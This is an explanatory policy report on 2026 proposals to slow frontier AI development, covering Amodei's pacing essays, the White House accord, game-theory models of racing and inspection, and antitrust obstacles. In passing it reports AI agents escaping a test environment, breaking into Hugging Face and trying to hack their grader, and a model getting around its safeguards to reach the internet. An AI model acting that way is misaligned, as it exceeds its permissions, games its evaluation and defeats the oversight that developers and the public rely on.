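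The Democrats are not united either. Mesa notes that the new members include both democratic socialists and moderates who won in states Trump had carried. So far, only a small fraction of the party has signed on to either bill. Finding 13 Republican senators to help override a veto looks nearly impossible before the next presidential election unless a disaster changes their minds.

A narrower measure has a better chance of passing. Congress has kept gene-edited embryos out of American clinical trials for years by adding a sentence to annual spending bills, which presidents sign because they need the rest of the bill. It could use the same method to deny new data centers federal loans or land. Pingree is in line to chair the House subcommittee that writes the budget of the Interior Department, which manages a great deal of federal land. Congress could also return to Husted's proposal to make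 data centers pay for their own power, which Trump had said he would sign, but companies could still build as much as they could afford.

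## The slowdown that AI company leaders asked for in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, while the bills in Congress waited for a vote, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. The heads of three other leading AI companies backed him within two days. In 2023, none of the leading developers had acted on the Future of Life Institute's letter.

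### From a break-in to an appeal

That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Agents are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, and these worked together in a large group, or swarm. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small.

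In early September, people inside the companies began to speak up. OpenAI's chief scientist said he hoped for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). The company had just announced that its AI agents did three days of work for every day of work its human researchers did. The same week, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone.

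Amodei gave two reasons for his appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He wrote that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

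Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave more cautious support, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026).

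### What Amodei means by pacing

Amodei did not ask for a pause. By "pacing" he means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
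2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Earlier in 2026, Amodei had called even a substantial slowing of AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop too. The September plan doesn't really solve that problem. It relies instead on American companies giving up part of their lead, which is why Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the government on the same day to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. The slower China advances, the more American companies can slow down without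 losing their lead.

Amodei also argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He expects an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly now, because researchers have models worth studying. His position is close to the late pause that several people favored in the 2023 debate. If he is right about the botnet, however, his timing left only 6 to 12 months to act.

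### A morally binding accord

The White House pushed back against the essay, and President Trump refused to slow American development. On September 29 he hosted industry leaders and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). That day he also signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so the accord covers ordinary AI despite its name.

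The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei says the accord also favored outside evaluators like those in his first step. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Webindia123, 2026, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*), but it is voluntary, so a company can break it without paying a fine or losing a license. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

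An audit can reveal that a company is careless, and a worried board can hold a model back. But the promises concern how well companies supervise their work, so a company could keep all of them without slowing down. The accord also left out Amazon and every Chinese developer.

### Why each side keeps going

The usual argument against slowing down is that the other side won't. A small game shows when that argument holds. It includes inspections, which Katja Grace's games, described earlier, left out.

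Two countries each choose whether to continue at full speed or slow down. If only one continues, it gains a lead worth 10 points, and the other country loses 10. Each country that continues also raises the risk of a disaster that would strike both. Let *h* be the cost of that extra risk to each of them, on the same scale. If *h* is 4, the payoffs to the first country are:

| | The rival slows down | The rival continues |
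|---|---|---|
| First country slows down | 0 | −14 |
| First country continues | 6 | −8 |

If the rival slows down, a country gets 6 points by continuing and 0 by slowing down. If the rival continues, the country gets −8 by continuing and −14 by slowing down. Each country therefore continues whatever the other does, even if neither is reckless or misinformed, and both end up with −8 when they could have had 0.

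As in Grace's games, the result reverses if the countries fear disaster enough. Once *h* is above 10, each country does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does. If *h* is 12, a country that continues gets −2 instead of 0 if its rival slows down, and −24 instead of −22 if its rival continues too. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100 points, ten times the value of the lead, *h* passes 10 when one country's program adds more than ten percentage points to the risk.

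When *h* is below 10, inspections can do the same job. Suppose both countries promise to slow down, and a country that cheats gets caught with probability *v*, early enough for the other to resume and cancel out the lead. An honest country gets 0. A cheat gets 10 − *h* if nobody notices and −2*h* if somebody does. Cheating stops paying when

*v* > (10 − *h*) / (10 + *h*)

| Cost of the extra risk (*h*) | Chance of detection needed |
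|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 7 | 18% |
| 10 or more | None |

The less a country fears AI, the more closely others have to watch it. If *h* is 4 for the United States and 1 for China, American inspectors need to catch 82% of Chinese cheating, while Chinese inspectors need to catch only 43% of American cheating. The points are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The hardest condition to meet is probably catching cheating early. If AI speeds up AI research as much as Amodei says, a few months of undetected work could be worth far more in 2027 than in 2023.

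AI companies are in much the same position as the two countries. An essay in Lawfare reports that one market-leading developer has said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Amodei's evaluators could verify this for rival companies, since they would see inside each one. For anyone who wants a stricter agreement later, the evaluators are the most useful part of his plan.

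### A hotline to Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to talk about AI. During a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei applauded. A hotline can keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it can't detect a secret training run. The Cold War offers some hope that a hotline can lead to an agreement on limits. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons nine years later, though that would be a very long time in AI.

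Other governments addressed the subject in a joint declaration, and the UN Security Council heard a briefing on it. The council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them, so the council can't restrain either country without that country's consent. There was another meeting in Shenzhen in November, but by December neither country had promised to slow its own AI development.

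The best public sign of Chinese concern is an essay published in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. It warned that advanced models already showed signs of slipping out of human control and that runaway progress in AI could threaten human survival. In the game's terms, this suggests that *h* is above zero for at least some people in the party. But the essay does not commit the government to anything, and a government that worries about AI may still think it safer to build the technology itself than to leave it to the Americans.

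Apart from risk, China has another reason to refuse: an equal slowdown by both countries would preserve the American lead. Suppose that being behind worsens China's position by 3 points. Overtaking the United States would then improve its position by 13 points instead of 10, and with *h* at 4 the chance of detection needed rises from 43% to 53%. Amodei wants to keep restricting chips while seeking an agreement, which has the same drawback because China would have to accept both second place and inspections. Beijing might be more interested if the United States offered to ease some controls in return for inspections, but that would shorten the lead that Amodei's plan depends on.

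### A speed limit for self-improvement

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a general pacing rule. That rule would let the government block the training or release of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined procedure so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had used a confidential letter to cut off Anthropic's own Fable and Mythos models.

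The speed limit is the most original part. AI companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, and Amodei does not object to that. He wants to prevent models from each building the next without any human understanding the process. Under his proposal, a company that trained a much more capable model would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic itself would begin with an experimental 14-day wait for models that "advance the frontier".

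A fixed wait has little effect on slow development and a large effect on fast development. The table shows how long each new generation would take if no work on it could begin until the wait was over:

| Time to build a generation without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 270 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 97 days |

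The wait would add only 8% to a six-month cycle but would triple a one-week cycle. Companies would lose less time than this suggests, because their researchers could keep working with the previous model. Companies could also release many small improvements and argue that none was large enough to trigger the wait. Evaluators inside a company could check which model its researchers were using, which satellite images of a data center would not show.

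The rule would place little burden on the public. It would apply to a few companies' internal research, and people could keep using any model they already had.

### How much time the companies have bought

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, according to a reader's comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

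The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much these measures would slow progress (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). In its median estimates, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout that period, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

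The six-week training delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the training run starts later but produces a better model. Belrose's warning about overhangs applies here on a small scale. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. All the figures come from modeling a process nobody has observed.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Commercially he is right, because the delay could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. But he had asked for an extra year or two, and six weeks is at most about a ninth of that, even without any catching up. One company can't delay much longer without falling behind its rivals.

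Meanwhile, development had sped up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that rate lasted a year, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks and still make as much progress as it would have made in about 21 months at the old pace. METR's work also supports Amodei's first step, because it showed that outsiders with enough access could measure a company's speed and publish a result unflattering to the company that had invited them.

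### Earlier promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies had already agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company now called Z.ai. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

Anthropic had made a firmer pledge earlier, in 2023, when it promised to pause training whenever its models outgrew its safety measures. In 2026 it revised the policy and dropped its unconditional promise to stop alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that a pause by a single company "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about the wider deliberation Anthropic considers missing. In the game's terms the revision was realistic, since a promise to stop whatever rivals do is hard to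 keep when continuing is to a company's advantage. But Anthropic made the change just as models were becoming dangerous enough for the promise to matter.

OpenAI's record is also mixed. In August 2026 it said it would slow development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns, and on September 3 it released Astra. Later in September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz. In mid-November it released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. None of this breaks Altman's promise, because pacing allows new models. But it is hard to hold a company to a promise to slow down when nobody has said how fast it would otherwise have gone.

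In October Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the companies would struggle to agree on one. Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which would be raised as safety measures and human abilities improved. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) implied that Altman himself could do something about the pace.

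The proposal has the same problem as Sanders's ban on superintelligence, because someone has to choose the people and tasks for the comparison. Brockman, a backer of Leading the Future, may sincerely prefer a single national standard to state laws, but no such standard exists yet, and he is funding opposition to the only binding limits the country has.

### Rivals may not be allowed to agree

American antitrust law would be an obstacle even for companies that trusted each other. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict their output, because doing so raises prices for customers. An agreement among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to delay their next models could look like such a restriction. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of an investigation may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when the public would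 clearly benefit.

Good intentions may not be an adequate defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society said that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court answered that Congress had already decided in favor of competition and the society could not argue otherwise. The AI companies would have a stronger case, because they would be delaying a danger instead of protecting their fees, but they could not be sure of winning. The biologists of 1974 did not face this legal risk because they were not selling anything.

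A company that slows down alone runs no such risk because it makes no agreement, which helps explain why nearly everything the companies have done so far is unilateral. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination "are legally challenging" and need the government's support. Congress could pass a narrow exemption for safety agreements, or impose the same waiting period on every company so that they would not have to agree on anything. A legal requirement would be safer for the public, because under an exemption the companies would write the rules and might add some that mainly kept out newcomers.

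### Self-interest

Many critics doubted Amodei's motives. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying "to stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, was more sympathetic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but argues that the company winning the race should not set its speed. He adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter about that article, that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. The company raised $81 billion in November, eleven days before it announced the training delay.

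Karpf's best point is about the comparison with banks, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside the staff. Banks listen to those supervisors because the government can punish them severely. An evaluator invited by a company can only report what it finds, and the company can withdraw the invitation. Amodei seems to accept this, since in his second essay he proposes making evaluators compulsory and letting the government block models.

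The charge of self-interest fits some of his proposals better than others. Tighter chip controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a power to block unsafe models would probably affect open-weight developers most. But the waiting period would slow the leading company and let others catch up, so self-interest does not easily explain why a leader would want it. Investors did not seem alarmed when Anthropic announced the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, although one day's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence.

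Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes an objection that holds even if Amodei is sincere. Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that its safety practices will spread, a strategy Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's lead also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner. Amodei grants that the strategy would still work to some extent if Anthropic were in second place. If so, Anthropic could keep much of its good influence while doing less to speed up the race.

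The steps taken so far would probably make little difference to the race with China, although other opponents call any American slowdown a gift to China. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so six weeks would use up between a ninth and a quarter of it at most. If Lifland's estimate of two or three days is correct, Anthropic's delay would barely help China, and would do little for safety for the same reason. The objection is stronger against a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which could use up as much as five months, nearly the whole lead at the low end of Amodei's range.

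### Quit, pause or negotiate

Yoshua Bengio, a scientist whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on its 2023 letter, lost patience with the frontier developers. On October 8 he urged their employees who care most about safety to leave. Amodei's story about recruits suggests that this could work, since a company that changes its practices to attract talented people might also do so to keep them. But many employees would have to leave at about the same time. If only a few of the most cautious left, the companies would lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision.

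Lifland wants governments to do much more than Amodei proposes. He doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is far too short for that, so he thinks an agreement with China is necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate hard. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

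This answers the objection that a unilateral pause would let China pull ahead, because the pause would end if the talks failed. Lifland's critics could still fairly object that the United States would use up some of its lead before knowing whether China would agree, and that Chinese negotiators could drag out the talks to gain time. A deadline would limit the loss, but only if the president was willing to leave the talks.

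In "Against SURA", Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, also defends a global pause by international agreement first, with a pause led by the companies as a fallback. The order matters because the two need different preparations. A global pause needs inspectors whom both governments trust. A pause led by American companies needs evaluators in their offices and either an antitrust exemption or a law that binds them all. So far the companies have let in the evaluators, but Congress has passed neither the exemption nor the law.
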